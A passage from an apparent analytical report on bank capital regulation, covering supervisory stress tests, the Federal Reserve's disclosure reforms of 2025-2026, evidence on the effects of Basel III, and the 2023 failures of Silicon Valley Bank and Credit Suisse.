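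The third figure is not the difference between the first two, because some banks had more capital than they needed and every bank had to have some left at the end. About $455 billion of the losses came from loans, according to the official summary reprinted in Calculated Risk's *Fed Releases Stress Test Results* (2009).

The last step was for banks to fill any capital shortfall. Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment* (2009) explains that a bank had until 8 June to write a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. The Treasury had promised to supply the capital if investors would not, and only GMAC, a car-loan company, ended up needing government money to fill its gap. This promise made it much safer to publish bad results, because depositors and creditors had less reason to pull their money from a bank that was short of capital.

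The scenario was too mild on unemployment, which averaged 9.3% in 2009, but too harsh on house prices, which fell much less than supervisors had assumed.

Congress made the tests a regular requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Since 2020 the results have also helped set each large bank's capital requirement, through the stress capital buffer. A Federal Reserve staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, defines the buffer as the fall in the bank's CET1 ratio from the start of the scenario to its lowest point, plus a year's planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets.

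Take a bank with risk-weighted assets of 500 and common equity of 50, a ratio of 10%. If it loses 30 in the scenario and earns 12, its equity falls to 32 and its ratio to 6.4%, a drop of 3.6 percentage points. Planned dividends of 2 add another 0.4 points, so the buffer is 4%. Added to the basic 4.5% minimum, this gives a requirement of 8.5%, or equity of 42.5. (The buffer can't go below 2.5%, and the largest banks must add their G-SIB surcharge.)

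### The tests that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

The United States had tied capital to a stress test once before. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies chartered by Congress that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee securities backed by those mortgages. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), tested them from 2002 to 2008, and both passed. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies and eventually put about $190 billion into them.

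*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found two main problems in how OFHEO projected losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. OFHEO never updated its model or parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing quickly. Its scenario was also too mild, with house prices falling by at most 13%, but they actually fell by 18%.

*Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), an earlier version of the study, emphasised that OFHEO had fully disclosed its test. To change the model, OFHEO had to go through a public rule-making process that gave the companies advance notice, which helps explain why it left the model unchanged. The supervisors of 2009, by contrast, wrote their scenario for the recession they were in and could overrule a bank's estimates. James McAndrews, the research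 director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that the OFHEO episode had lessons for bank tests (Roland, 2015, *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds*).

### Europe, Britain and China

European supervisors published their first results for individual banks in July 2010. Seven of the 91 banks failed the test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, far below the American figure. Ireland's two largest banks both passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In 2011 eight of 90 banks failed the test, with a shortfall of €2.5 billion. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed comfortably that July, but the two countries' governments had to rescue it in October.

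National authorities ran most of the work on their own banks, which gave them both the opportunity and a motive to be lenient. Investors at the time worried mainly about government debt, but the 2010 test applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading, and banks held most of their government bonds in other accounts. Europe also had no common fund to recapitalise a bank if its own government was short of money, so a rigorous test could have revealed a capital shortfall that nobody was ready to cover.

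The ECB's 2014 exercise was more convincing. Before running the scenario, examiners checked how 130 banks valued their loans and other assets, and marked them down by €48 billion. Twenty-five banks turned out to be short of capital, by €25 billion in total, though 12 had already raised enough during the year. The exercise may have improved because a central bank is more independent of politicians and banks than the earlier organisers were. But the ECB was also about to take over as the banks' supervisor, so it had a strong reason to find hidden losses before they became its responsibility.

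British supervisors used stress tests in 2009 to judge how much capital their banks needed. The Bank of England started regular tests of the whole banking system in 2014. In that year's scenario, house prices fell by 35% and unemployment reached 12%. One of the eight lenders tested, the Co-operative Bank, failed the test and had to revise its plans. The Bank of England later made its scenarios harsher in good times and milder in bad ones, so that banks would build up capital before a downturn.

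Chinese regulators were asking banks to test themselves against large falls in property prices by 2010, and the central bank now runs tests on a very large scale, covering about 4,000 banks in 2021. It publishes totals without naming the banks that fail. "Stress test" is thus a name for practices of very different severity, and the fact that a country has one says little about how strict it is. (Walter's term "mock compliance" would fit the weakest of them.)

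### How much the countries coordinated

The Basel Committee published draft principles for stress testing in January 2009, a month before the American test began, and a final version in May. Six of the 21 principles were for supervisors, and one advised them to consider tests based on common scenarios. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had included stress tests in their assessments of countries' financial systems since 1999. In 2010 the Fund made these assessments compulsory, at least every five years, for 25 economies with important financial sectors. For the Fund's first assessment of China, published in 2011, its staff and the Chinese authorities jointly stress-tested the country's 17 largest commercial banks.

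European coordination went much further. A committee of EU supervisors organised the 2010 test, and from 2011 EU law gave the task to a new agency, the European Banking Authority. The agency uses one scenario and one method for the whole EU. The ECB carried out its 2014 stress test in cooperation with the agency. The tests therefore spread with some international coordination.

International coordination gave supervisors a shared method for stress tests, but no agreement fixed how severe a scenario had to be, how much capital a bank had to have left, or what would happen to a bank that fell short. The Basel principles did not require supervisors to copy the American practice of publishing each bank's result and making banks that fell short raise capital. Coordination therefore doesn't explain why the Bank of England, for example, chose to run its tests in public and attach consequences to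 the results.

### Imitation and competition

Alex Brazier, a senior official at the Bank of England, said that other central banks saw the American test as a great success and wanted to repeat it. Bernanke also later described the test as a turning point in the crisis. If Brazier's explanation is right, there was no race to the top, since a government that copies a policy because it worked elsewhere would do so even if its own banks had no foreign rivals. Imitation is closer to the shared-shock explanation, except that one country had already tried a remedy.

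European countries faced some competitive pressure to publish their stress test results. In June 2010 investors suspected Spanish banks of hiding losses on property, and many of the banks were struggling to borrow. Spain announced that it would publish its test results, and the next day EU leaders agreed to publish results for the other large European banks, although Germany had been reluctant. After Spain's announcement, investors might have taken another country's silence as an admission that its banks were weak.

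This is the closest stress tests came to a race to the top, and it produced the weak tests of 2010. Governments under pressure from investors wanted good results, and a lenient test is a cheaper way to get them than new capital, at least until a bank that passed runs into trouble. Spain tested an unusually large number of banks, including small savings banks, and accounted for five of the seven failures. A country that tests more thoroughly than its neighbours can therefore look worse than they do, which gives it a reason to be less thorough next time.

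There is little sign that countries are competing to drop stress tests, even though a severe test can raise capital requirements and so put a country's banks at the disadvantage Dell'Ariccia and Marquez describe. One reason may be that ending a public test would alarm investors. Undercutting is also hard to detect, because each country writes its own scenario and a government can keep the test but make it easier.

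### What investors learned, and how banks behaved

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, examined how the share prices of the 19 American banks moved around the 2009 announcements. They compared each bank's return with the return predicted from the overall market's movement, and attributed the difference to the news. Investors had largely worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares of banks with larger shortfalls than investors had expected did worse. Oana-Maria Georgescu and colleagues at the ECB found in 2017 that the European results of 2014 and 2016 also gave investors new information.

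Such studies assume that nothing else moved bank shares at the same time. Newspapers also reported a shortfall of about $34 billion at Bank of America before the official announcement, which would tend to make the reaction on the day too small. Share prices show only that the results were informative, and investors can learn something even from a test that is too mild to make banks safe.

Some evidence suggests that banks gamed the tests. Marcia Cornett and colleagues compared banks large enough for the Federal Reserve's tests with smaller banks in the years up to 2013. The cutoff was first $100 billion in assets and later $50 billion. The tested banks paid out less than the others in dividends and share buybacks in the quarter before a test, and more in the other quarters. They seem to have built up capital for the test and released it afterwards. Banks that crossed the cutoff also began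 to spend more on lobbying. But large banks differ from smaller ones in other ways, and some banks may have deliberately stayed below the cutoff, so the tests may not explain all of these differences.

Thomas Schneider, Philip Strahan and Jun Yang (2020), in *Bank Stress Testing: Public Interest or Regulatory Capture?*, asked whether influential banks got easier tests and found no sign that political or regulatory connections helped. The large trading banks faced the toughest tests, and failed more often than other banks even though they submitted more cautious plans for paying out capital. Failing a test could also reduce a bank's market value, as when Citigroup's fell by about 6% after the Federal Reserve rejected its plan in March 2014.

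On this evidence, banks gamed the tests only modestly, and the largest could not escape them. But all of the evidence comes from years when the Federal Reserve kept the details of its models secret, so it doesn't show how banks behave when they know the equations.

### The lawsuit

The Federal Reserve has always published its scenarios, and in 2019 it began to disclose more about its models, including the main variables in each but not the full equations. Banks complained that they couldn't tell how a new line of business would affect their capital requirement, or why the requirement had changed from one year to the next. The problem is different in Europe, where banks project their own losses using a published method and the ECB checks the results against its own models.

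American banks also had a legal argument. A federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before the rule binds anyone. Once the stress test helped set a capital requirement, banks could argue that the secret models were in effect rules that had skipped this step. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, and other industry groups called openness "critical" for the Federal Reserve to meet its obligations under administrative procedure law.

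On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would make its stress test more transparent, citing changes in the law. Industry groups sued it within days, complaining of opaque models and volatile requirements. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) lists the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the Ohio Bankers League among the plaintiffs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) reported that both sides later asked the court to pause the case while the Federal Reserve wrote new rules.

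Michael Barr, who opposed the eventual rules, was still the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision when it made that announcement. His successor, Michelle Bowman, took office in June 2025 and favoured openness on principle, but said the board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable. The pressure on the Federal Reserve was therefore mainly domestic and legal. Whatever its effect on capital, the change is poor evidence of a race to the bottom between countries, because neither the officials nor the banks based their arguments on more lenient tests abroad.

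### The October 2025 proposal and Barr's objections

On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to propose publishing the models in full, including their equations, coefficients and known limitations. Under the proposal, it would also invite comments every year on the scenario and on any material change to a model. Aiken and colleagues define a material change as one that would move any bank's projected CET1 ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. The board released the model documents with the proposal.

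Barr cast the vote against it. He had compared disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance" in a speech the previous month, quoted in *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’* (Hintze, 2026). His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) set out ten objections. The easiest to illustrate is that banks could game the test.

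The earlier bank, with risk-weighted assets of 500 and a buffer of 4%, can choose between two kinds of loan with the same risk weight. The published model projects losses of 10% on the first kind, and the bank agrees. The model projects 5% on the second kind, but the bank's own data point to 12%. If the bank replaces 100 of the first with 100 of the second, its projected losses fall by 5, its buffer falls to 3% and its required equity falls from 42.5 to 37.5. By its own estimate, though, it would lose 2 more in a recession. If many banks make the same swap, they are all exposed to the same error, which Barr regards as a new risk to the whole system. Before the crisis, banks had similarly designed mortgage securities to fit rating agencies' models, which they roughly understood.

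Barr also expects the models to become rigid, because each important change will need a round of public comment. He expects the comments to push toward leniency, since banks will object where a model is too harsh but not where it is too lenient. He pointed out that the board could not make the models secret again if the comments persuaded it that disclosure was a mistake.

Barr's most concrete complaint was about the model changes that came with the proposal. If the Federal Reserve had used the new models of credit, trading and operational losses in 2024 or 2025, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, and banks would have appeared to keep roughly $115 billion more capital in the scenario. The board expected a new model of banks' earnings to offset most of this, leaving requirements about the same overall. Barr doubted that the offset would last,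 because the earnings model relied partly on the banks' own estimates.

### The case for openness

Aiken and colleagues supported the proposal but acknowledged that disclosure could delay improvements to the models while risks built up, and could encourage banks to rely on the same model. They thought the benefits outweighed these drawbacks because academics and analysts could find mistakes, investors could judge a bank's risks better, and banks could plan their lending with fewer surprises. Bowman also supported the proposal but put more weight on fairness, arguing in a statement from the Federal Reserve (2025) that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny".

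Randal Quarles, who held Bowman's post from 2017 to 2021, argued in 2018 that examiners could guard against gaming by watching for changes in a bank's portfolio that reduced its losses only in the test. This would work best against crude tricks, such as a hedge that a bank adds just before the test and drops afterwards. Examiners would find it harder to object to a bank that gradually makes more of a legal kind of loan.

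The proposal's schedule would make the tests somewhat harder to game. The Federal Reserve would publish each scenario around 15 October but test the assets banks held on 30 September, so a bank could not rearrange its loans after reading the scenario. Banks could still exploit the models, which stay much the same from year to year, and new published guides for variables such as share prices and bond yields would make future scenarios easier to predict.

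The OFHEO episode supports Barr's worry about ossified models more than his worry about gaming. Frame and colleagues blame a frozen model and a mild scenario, and either would have done damage even if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not tried to exploit them. The Federal Reserve has more room to adjust its models than OFHEO used, because it can make small changes without consultation and expects to revise the models regularly. But it may struggle to make a large change quickly, as a new risk would require.

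Early evidence is mixed on whether comments push in one direction. Hintze reports that in December 2025 the Bank Policy Institute and five other trade groups praised the Federal Reserve for publishing the 2026 scenario but called parts of it "overly severe and implausible". Barr had predicted this kind of comment. But Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that the final scenario was substantially similar to the draft, with unemployment still rising to 10%.

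### The final rule

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve also decided to leave banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027, so that it could consider public comments before using the models to set new ones. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, and described the frozen buffers as the stagnation he had warned about. He objected separately to model changes that made the 2026 test milder. One of these changes cut the time the test allows banks to sell securitised products in a crisis from 12 months to three. Til Schuermann of the consultancy Oliver Wyman, who was otherwise not yet worried, told Hintze that this change was "a bit aggressive".

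Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' combined capital fell less in that June's test than in any since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. The smaller fall could be due to safer banks, a milder scenario or more lenient models, and the headline figure alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

On 30 September 2026 the board adopted the final rules, again by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules closely follow the proposals and require the Federal Reserve to seek comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Bao's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and that the worse result will count. That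 should make it harder for them to prepare for one particular shock.

From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. It expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging will also delay the increase in a bank's buffer when its risks grow suddenly. If its test result goes from 3% to 5% and stays there, the buffer will rise to only 4% in the first year and reach 5% in the second.

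Barr said that the rules would significantly weaken the test, while the banks' associations welcomed them. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wanted the Federal Reserve to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to look for weaknesses. This would remove much of the banks' reason to game the models and much of their legal case for seeing them, but something else would have to replace the stress capital buffer.

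## What the stricter rules achieved, and the bank failures of 2023

Large international banks' CET1 ratios rose from below 10% in 2011 to 14.3% at the end of 2024, with most of the rise in the first few years. In Europe, according to Esho, the ratio rose from 6.5% in 2011 to 13.5% in 2017. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2018), which covers a slightly different set of banks, gives end-2017 averages of 13.7% in Europe, 12.2% in the Americas and 12.9% elsewhere. In 2011, by contrast, European and American banks had Tier 1 ratios more than two percentage points below those in the rest of the world.

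Banks achieved this mainly by adding capital. The Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025* shows common equity at large international banks rising from €1.2 trillion in June 2011 to €3.0 trillion in June 2025. In June 2025, European banks had the highest Tier 1 ratios of the three regions but the lowest leverage ratios, at 5.0% against 5.7% in the Americas and 7.0% elsewhere. Low risk weights explain much of the difference, as they did for the Swedish banks in 2013.

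### How much of the increase came from the rules

Bank capital would probably have risen after 2008 even without Basel III, because the crisis had frightened investors and bankers as well as regulators. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) tried to isolate the effect of the rules by comparing banks that started with low capital ratios with banks that already had high ones. It used data from 2011 to 2019, with about 200 banks in the main tests. The researchers recorded each bank's ratio when its country first proposed its version of a rule, then followed the bank for five years. They allowed for lasting differences between banks, trends common to all of them, and economic growth, interest rates and market volatility.

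CET1 ratios rose more over the five years at banks that started with lower ones, by an extra 0.18 points for each percentage point lower at the start. A bank that began at 7% would gain about 0.9 points more than one that began at 12%. The effect was stronger for the 30-day liquidity rule, where weak banks closed about two-fifths of the gap with stronger ones.

These results suggest that the rules mattered, but they don't show how much. The average CET1 ratio in the Committee's data rose by about six percentage points between 2011 and 2021, but the comparison excludes any increase common to all banks. That common increase could have come from the rules, the shock of the crisis or pressure from investors. Weak banks might also have caught up without a new rule, since an unusually low ratio sometimes reflects one bad year. Leverage ratios also rose on average, but no faster at the banks that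 started with the lowest ones.

A supplementary comparison within Japan deals with some of these problems. Japan applied Basel III to its internationally active banks but not to its other banks, and the first group raised their CET1 ratios by more. Both groups had the same government and the same economy, so a shared shock is a less likely explanation. (The international banks also had more dealings with foreign investors, who may have wanted more capital from them anyway.)

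The Committee then checked whether investors thought the banks were safer. The cost of insuring a bank's debt against default fell more over five years if its CET1 ratio had been lower, by an extra 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in the ratio. Only 46 banks had usable data, and Moody's estimates of default risk showed no clear effect of the capital rules. Insurance costs also fell for banks in general, but stayed above their pre-crisis level. The higher costs don't mean that banks were riskier than in 2006, because investors had badly underestimated the danger then.

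### Lending and the cost of funding

Banks had warned that higher requirements would reduce lending. In the Committee's main tests, loans at banks with low capital ratios grew about as fast as at other banks. But in tests that started from the publication of the international standards instead of the later national proposals, loans grew significantly more slowly at banks with low ratios. Many banks had probably started to adjust before their own governments acted, so the main tests probably understate the effect. Total lending still grew in most countries, although it might have grown faster without the rules.

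More capital may also help banks lend in a downturn. In at least some of the Committee's tests, banks with higher CET1 ratios increased their lending more during the pandemic. Hernández de Cos concludes from this and other research that the reduction in lending is largely temporary, and that better-capitalised banks lend more over the medium term.

The cost of debt fell more at banks that had started with lower CET1 ratios. For each percentage point lower, it fell by an extra 0.06 percentage points over three years, though the effect was no longer statistically significant after five. The cost of equity also fell more at banks that had started with low leverage ratios. These tests cover fewer than 70 listed banks, in years when interest rates were low almost everywhere.

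A race to the top requires a reward such as cheaper debt, and this evidence for one is broader than the low borrowing costs of four Swedish banks. But it compares weak and strong banks as both came under new rules, so it does not show that a country gained anything by being stricter than its neighbours. The reward also seems to have been too small to make weak banks raise capital on their own before the crisis.

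### Why the predicted cost of the final reforms shrank

The last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, changed how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee regularly asked banks how much more capital they would need as a result. Esho reports the answers of 29 large banks. In 2017 the median bank expected its minimum requirement to rise by about 8%, and some banks expected increases of 20% to 50%. By the end of 2024 the median expected increase was roughly zero, and no bank expected such large increases.

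Esho suggests two explanations and thinks both are partly right. Some banks changed their portfolios to reduce the effect of the rules, and some had exaggerated that effect. Banks supplied the early figures while governments were still deciding how to apply the agreement, so the banks had a reason to be pessimistic.

The method also exaggerated the cost even when banks answered honestly. Buch (2025), who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, points out in *The evidence is in* that such studies assume banks will not change their balance sheets in response. She also notes that European estimates based on newer data tend to show smaller increases, as one would expect if banks had been adjusting all along.

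Part of the fall is probably an artefact of how the Committee measures the increase. It compares the rules a bank already follows with the complete final rules, so once a country has adopted the reforms, most of the increase drops out of the estimate. The Committee attributes a fall in the average during the first half of 2025 to progress in implementation. Some real increases also do not show up in the median. The Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024* puts the average increase at 1.4%. Six months later, the estimated increases were 1.0% for Europe and 3.9% for the rest of the world, while the full reforms would have lowered requirements in the Americas by 1.7%.

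The early figures were a poor guide to the eventual cost, but the later ones don't prove that the reforms cost nothing. Whether the adjustment was good depends on how banks made it. A bank that stops making its riskiest loans needs less capital because it is safer, but if another lender makes those loans instead, the financial system may be no safer.

### Where the risk went

Much lending now takes place outside banks. Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, has grown rapidly, and Esho cites estimates as high as $2 trillion to $3 trillion. According to the Financial Stability Board, non-banks, a category that also includes pension funds and insurers, held about half of the world's financial assets in 2024. Non-bank lenders face lighter capital rules than banks, or none.

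Bank regulation explains some of this growth. Hernández de Cos cites several studies in which non-banks filled at least part of the gap when stricter rules made banks lend less, as one would expect from DeAngelo and Stulz's argument. But low interest rates also led pension funds and insurers to look for higher returns, and some borrowers like dealing with a single fund that can decide quickly. No one knows how much of the $2 trillion to $3 trillion would be on banks' books under the old rules.

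Moving lending from banks to non-banks has some advantages. Many private credit funds lock in their investors' money for years, so they can't suffer a run as a bank can, and no government insures that money. But Hernández de Cos cites evidence that in a crisis, non-banks cut their lending to companies much more than banks do. Regulators also know less about who has borrowed from whom.

Banks are still exposed to the risk because they lend to the funds. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank can also pay a fund to take on part of the risk of loans that stay on the bank's books. Suppose a bank has 1,000 of business loans with a risk weight of 100%. A fund agrees to cover the first 100 of losses and hands over 100 as collateral. If the remaining 900 gets a risk weight of 20%, the bank's risk-weighted assets fall from 1,000 to 180. Its leverage ratio doesn't change, because it still owns all the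 loans. But if the fund borrowed 60 of its 100 from a second bank, some of the risk has only moved from one bank to another.

The collapse of Archegos, a private investment firm, in March 2021 showed how such losses can return. Archegos had borrowed from several large banks to bet on the shares of a few companies, and no bank knew the full size of Archegos's positions. When the shares fell, the banks lost around $10 billion in total, more than half of it at Credit Suisse.

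This shift can weaken the effect of a strict rule without any government relaxing its standards. It is regulatory arbitrage, and becomes a race to the bottom only if governments loosen bank rules to win the business back. A comparison of national capital requirements would not reveal the shift.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the 2018 law

In *Resilient by design*, Thedéen (2025), who chairs the Basel Committee, credits Basel III for banks not amplifying any of more than a dozen market disturbances over the previous decade. The pandemic was the most severe of these disturbances, but governments and central banks supported borrowers on such a scale that the effect of the rules is hard to separate from the effect of that support, as the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* acknowledges. The bank failures of March 2023 are more informative, and harder to reconcile with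 Thedéen's account, because the trouble began at the banks themselves.

After the financial crisis, American banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter standards than smaller ones. In May 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve and other regulators sorted large banks into four categories and set the lightest requirements for most of those with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

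Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew into this lightest category. It did not have to meet Basel III's 30-day liquidity rule. It could also ignore unrealised losses on its bonds when calculating regulatory capital, and it would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. These exemptions did not break the Basel agreement, which applies only to internationally active banks. Buch notes that the EU chose to apply the standards to all its banks.

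Competition with foreign banks seems to have had little to do with the 2018 law. Its supporters argued mainly that the rules were too costly for banks that did not threaten the financial system. Greg Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, had asked the Senate in 2015 for a higher threshold for the stricter rules. This looks more like the cycle of complacency that Barr described than a race between countries.

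Silicon Valley Bank's deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as money poured into start-ups. The bank put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which were almost certain to pay in full but lost value as interest rates rose. A ten-year bond with a face value of $100 that pays $1.50 a year is worth about $80 once similar new bonds pay $4. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such a loss if it intends to keep the bond until it matures, which makes sense as long as the bank never has to sell early. By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it intended to keep until they matured, and its equity was about $16 billion.

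By then, start-ups were running short of new investment and withdrawing their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise more than $2 billion in capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many depositors knew one another. They withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. Two days later the government guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also failed.

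The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, led by Barr and published that April, first blamed the bank's managers, who had removed protection against rising rates and changed their model's assumptions when it showed too much risk. It also blamed supervisors, who had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and then slow to make it act. Finally, it blamed the looser rules of 2019 and a change in supervisory policy that made staff feel they needed more evidence before intervening.

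The evidence against the looser rules is real but limited. The review estimated that under the earlier rules Silicon Valley Bank would have had to meet the full liquidity requirement, and would have missed it by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023, so it would probably have had to change course sooner. But the liquidity rule generally assumes that companies withdraw 40% of their uninsured deposits over 30 days, and the bank's customers tried to withdraw about 85% of all its deposits in two days. Counting the losses on the bonds it was willing to sell would have lowered its CET1 ratio from about 12% to a little over 10%, still well above the required 7%. An earlier stress test might not have helped either, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in 2022 and 2023 had interest rates staying low or falling.

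A more basic flaw was that neither capital ratio counted the main danger, interest-rate risk. Risk weights reflect the chance that a borrower will default, and these borrowers were not going to default. The leverage ratio used the bonds' book value, so it missed the losses too. The Basel standards leave this risk largely to supervisors, who can demand extra capital from a bank that takes too much of it.

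That makes supervision the most important failure. The bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, but supervisors did not issue a formal finding about these breaches until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix some of them, but had not yet delivered it.

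There is disagreement about how far policy made the supervisors timid. Barr wanted tighter rules and had an interest in blaming decisions made before he arrived. Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, criticised the review as the work of a single board member and called for an independent review. But supervisors could have acted on the bank's interest-rate risk under either set of rules.

The episode also undermined the reasoning behind the 2018 law. Hernández de Cos concludes that a bank outside the G-SIB list can still endanger others, particularly those with similar businesses or funding. The American government treated the two banks as a threat to the whole system when it guaranteed their deposits, although its rules had classed them as too small to pose one.

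### Credit Suisse

Weak capital rules explain much less well the failure of Credit Suisse, one of the two banks that Switzerland's strict regime was meant for. Its CET1 ratio was 14.1% at the end of 2022. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss National Bank and the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, said that the bank met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Four days later the government announced that UBS would take it over.

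Credit Suisse had been losing its customers' confidence for years. Besides its losses on Archegos, it had to freeze $10 billion of funds linked to the failed finance company Greensill. It lost 7.3 billion francs in 2022, and customers withdrew 138 billion francs of deposits in the last three months of that year. Shortly after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Credit Suisse disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial reporting, its largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money, and withdrawals accelerated again.

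UBS paid 3 billion francs in its own shares. The public support had three main parts, only two of which were guarantees by the Swiss state.

| Support announced in March 2023 | Maximum, in francs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State guarantee of central bank loans to Credit Suisse | 100 billion | Loans repaid by the end of May 2023; guarantee ended in August |
| State guarantee to UBS against losses on certain Credit Suisse assets, after UBS had borne the first 5 billion | 9 billion | Never used; ended in August 2023 |
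| Further central bank loans with priority in bankruptcy but no state guarantee | 100 billion | Repaid by August 2023 |

The state's guarantees thus came to 109 billion francs, roughly a seventh of Swiss GDP. Credit Suisse's total borrowing from the central bank, which also included ordinary emergency loans, peaked at 168 billion. The state lost nothing and earned about 200 million francs in fees, but in March nobody could be sure it would avoid a loss.

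Credit Suisse's capital ratio did not reflect the problems investors saw. Just before the rescue, the stock market valued the bank at about 7 billion francs, while its accounts showed equity of 45 billion. Investors evidently expected further losses or doubted that the business could earn much again. A ratio based on the accounts reflects a loss only after the bank has recorded it, and gives little warning that customers are leaving.

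The contingent convertible bonds that made up most of Switzerland's extra requirement had the same weakness. Credit Suisse's bonds were to be written off if its capital ratio fell below a set level, but the ratio never came close to that level. FINMA instead wrote off about 16 billion francs of them under a different clause, which applied once the state had provided extraordinary support. The bonds therefore absorbed losses, but too late to keep the bank going. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off had been unlawful, and FINMA appealed. In its 2022 evaluation, the Basel Committee had reached no firm conclusion about how well such instruments absorb losses.

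The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had seen many of the problems at Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action. It lacked some powers that other supervisors have, such as the power to fine a bank. But it had also eased the rules from 2017 by letting the parent company value its subsidiaries more generously when calculating its capital, so the requirement applied to the parent was less strict than the published one. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised that decision in December 2024, though it held the bank's management chiefly responsible for the failure.

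The capital may still have helped. With less of it, Credit Suisse might have failed after Archegos, or UBS might have demanded a larger guarantee. But strict rules did not give the bank the commercial advantage that Swiss officials had hoped for in 2010. Its wealthy customers, who were supposed to value safety, left even though its CET1 ratio was higher than those of many large American rivals.

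## Loosening and delay, 2023 to December 2026

The bank failures of 2023 came while governments were preparing to apply the last part of Basel III, the 2017 agreement on how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee had set a deadline of January 2022, then extended it by a year because of the pandemic. By 5 December 2026 the United States had still not adopted it. Britain had postponed all of its version to January 2027, and the EU had postponed the part that covers trading. Both gave delays abroad as a reason.

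### Three American versions

In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed rules that they expected to raise CET1 requirements by 16% at the affected bank holding companies. For the biggest banks the increase was 19%, according to Banking Dive. (These are percentages of the requirement itself, so a 16% increase would raise a requirement of 10% of risk-weighted assets to 11.6%.) Banks ran television advertisements against the proposal and threatened to sue. In a September 2024 speech, Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version that would have raised requirements by 9% for G-SIBs. Regulators never formally proposed this version, although EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* calls it a re-proposal. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and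 in June 2025 Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took over Barr's former post.

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 for a replacement, with Barr against. The three-member board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation backed it unanimously, as National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reported. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes the package's three parts. The largest banks would follow a version of the Basel rules, most other banks would get lower standard risk weights, and the Federal Reserve would calculate its G-SIB surcharge differently. Most of the estimates below come from the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), but those for the surcharge alone and for the leverage ratio come from Barr's dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital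 Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026).

| Changes counted | Banks | Change in requirement |
|---|---|---|
| G-SIB surcharge alone | Largest | CET1 −3.8% |
| Surcharge and Basel rules | Largest | CET1 −2.4% |
| The same, plus stress-test changes | Largest | CET1 −4.8% |
| The same, plus the 2025 leverage-ratio change | G-SIBs | Tier 1 −6.0% |
| Lower standard risk weights | Other large banks | −3.0% |
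| The same, plus stress-test changes | Other large banks | −5.2% |
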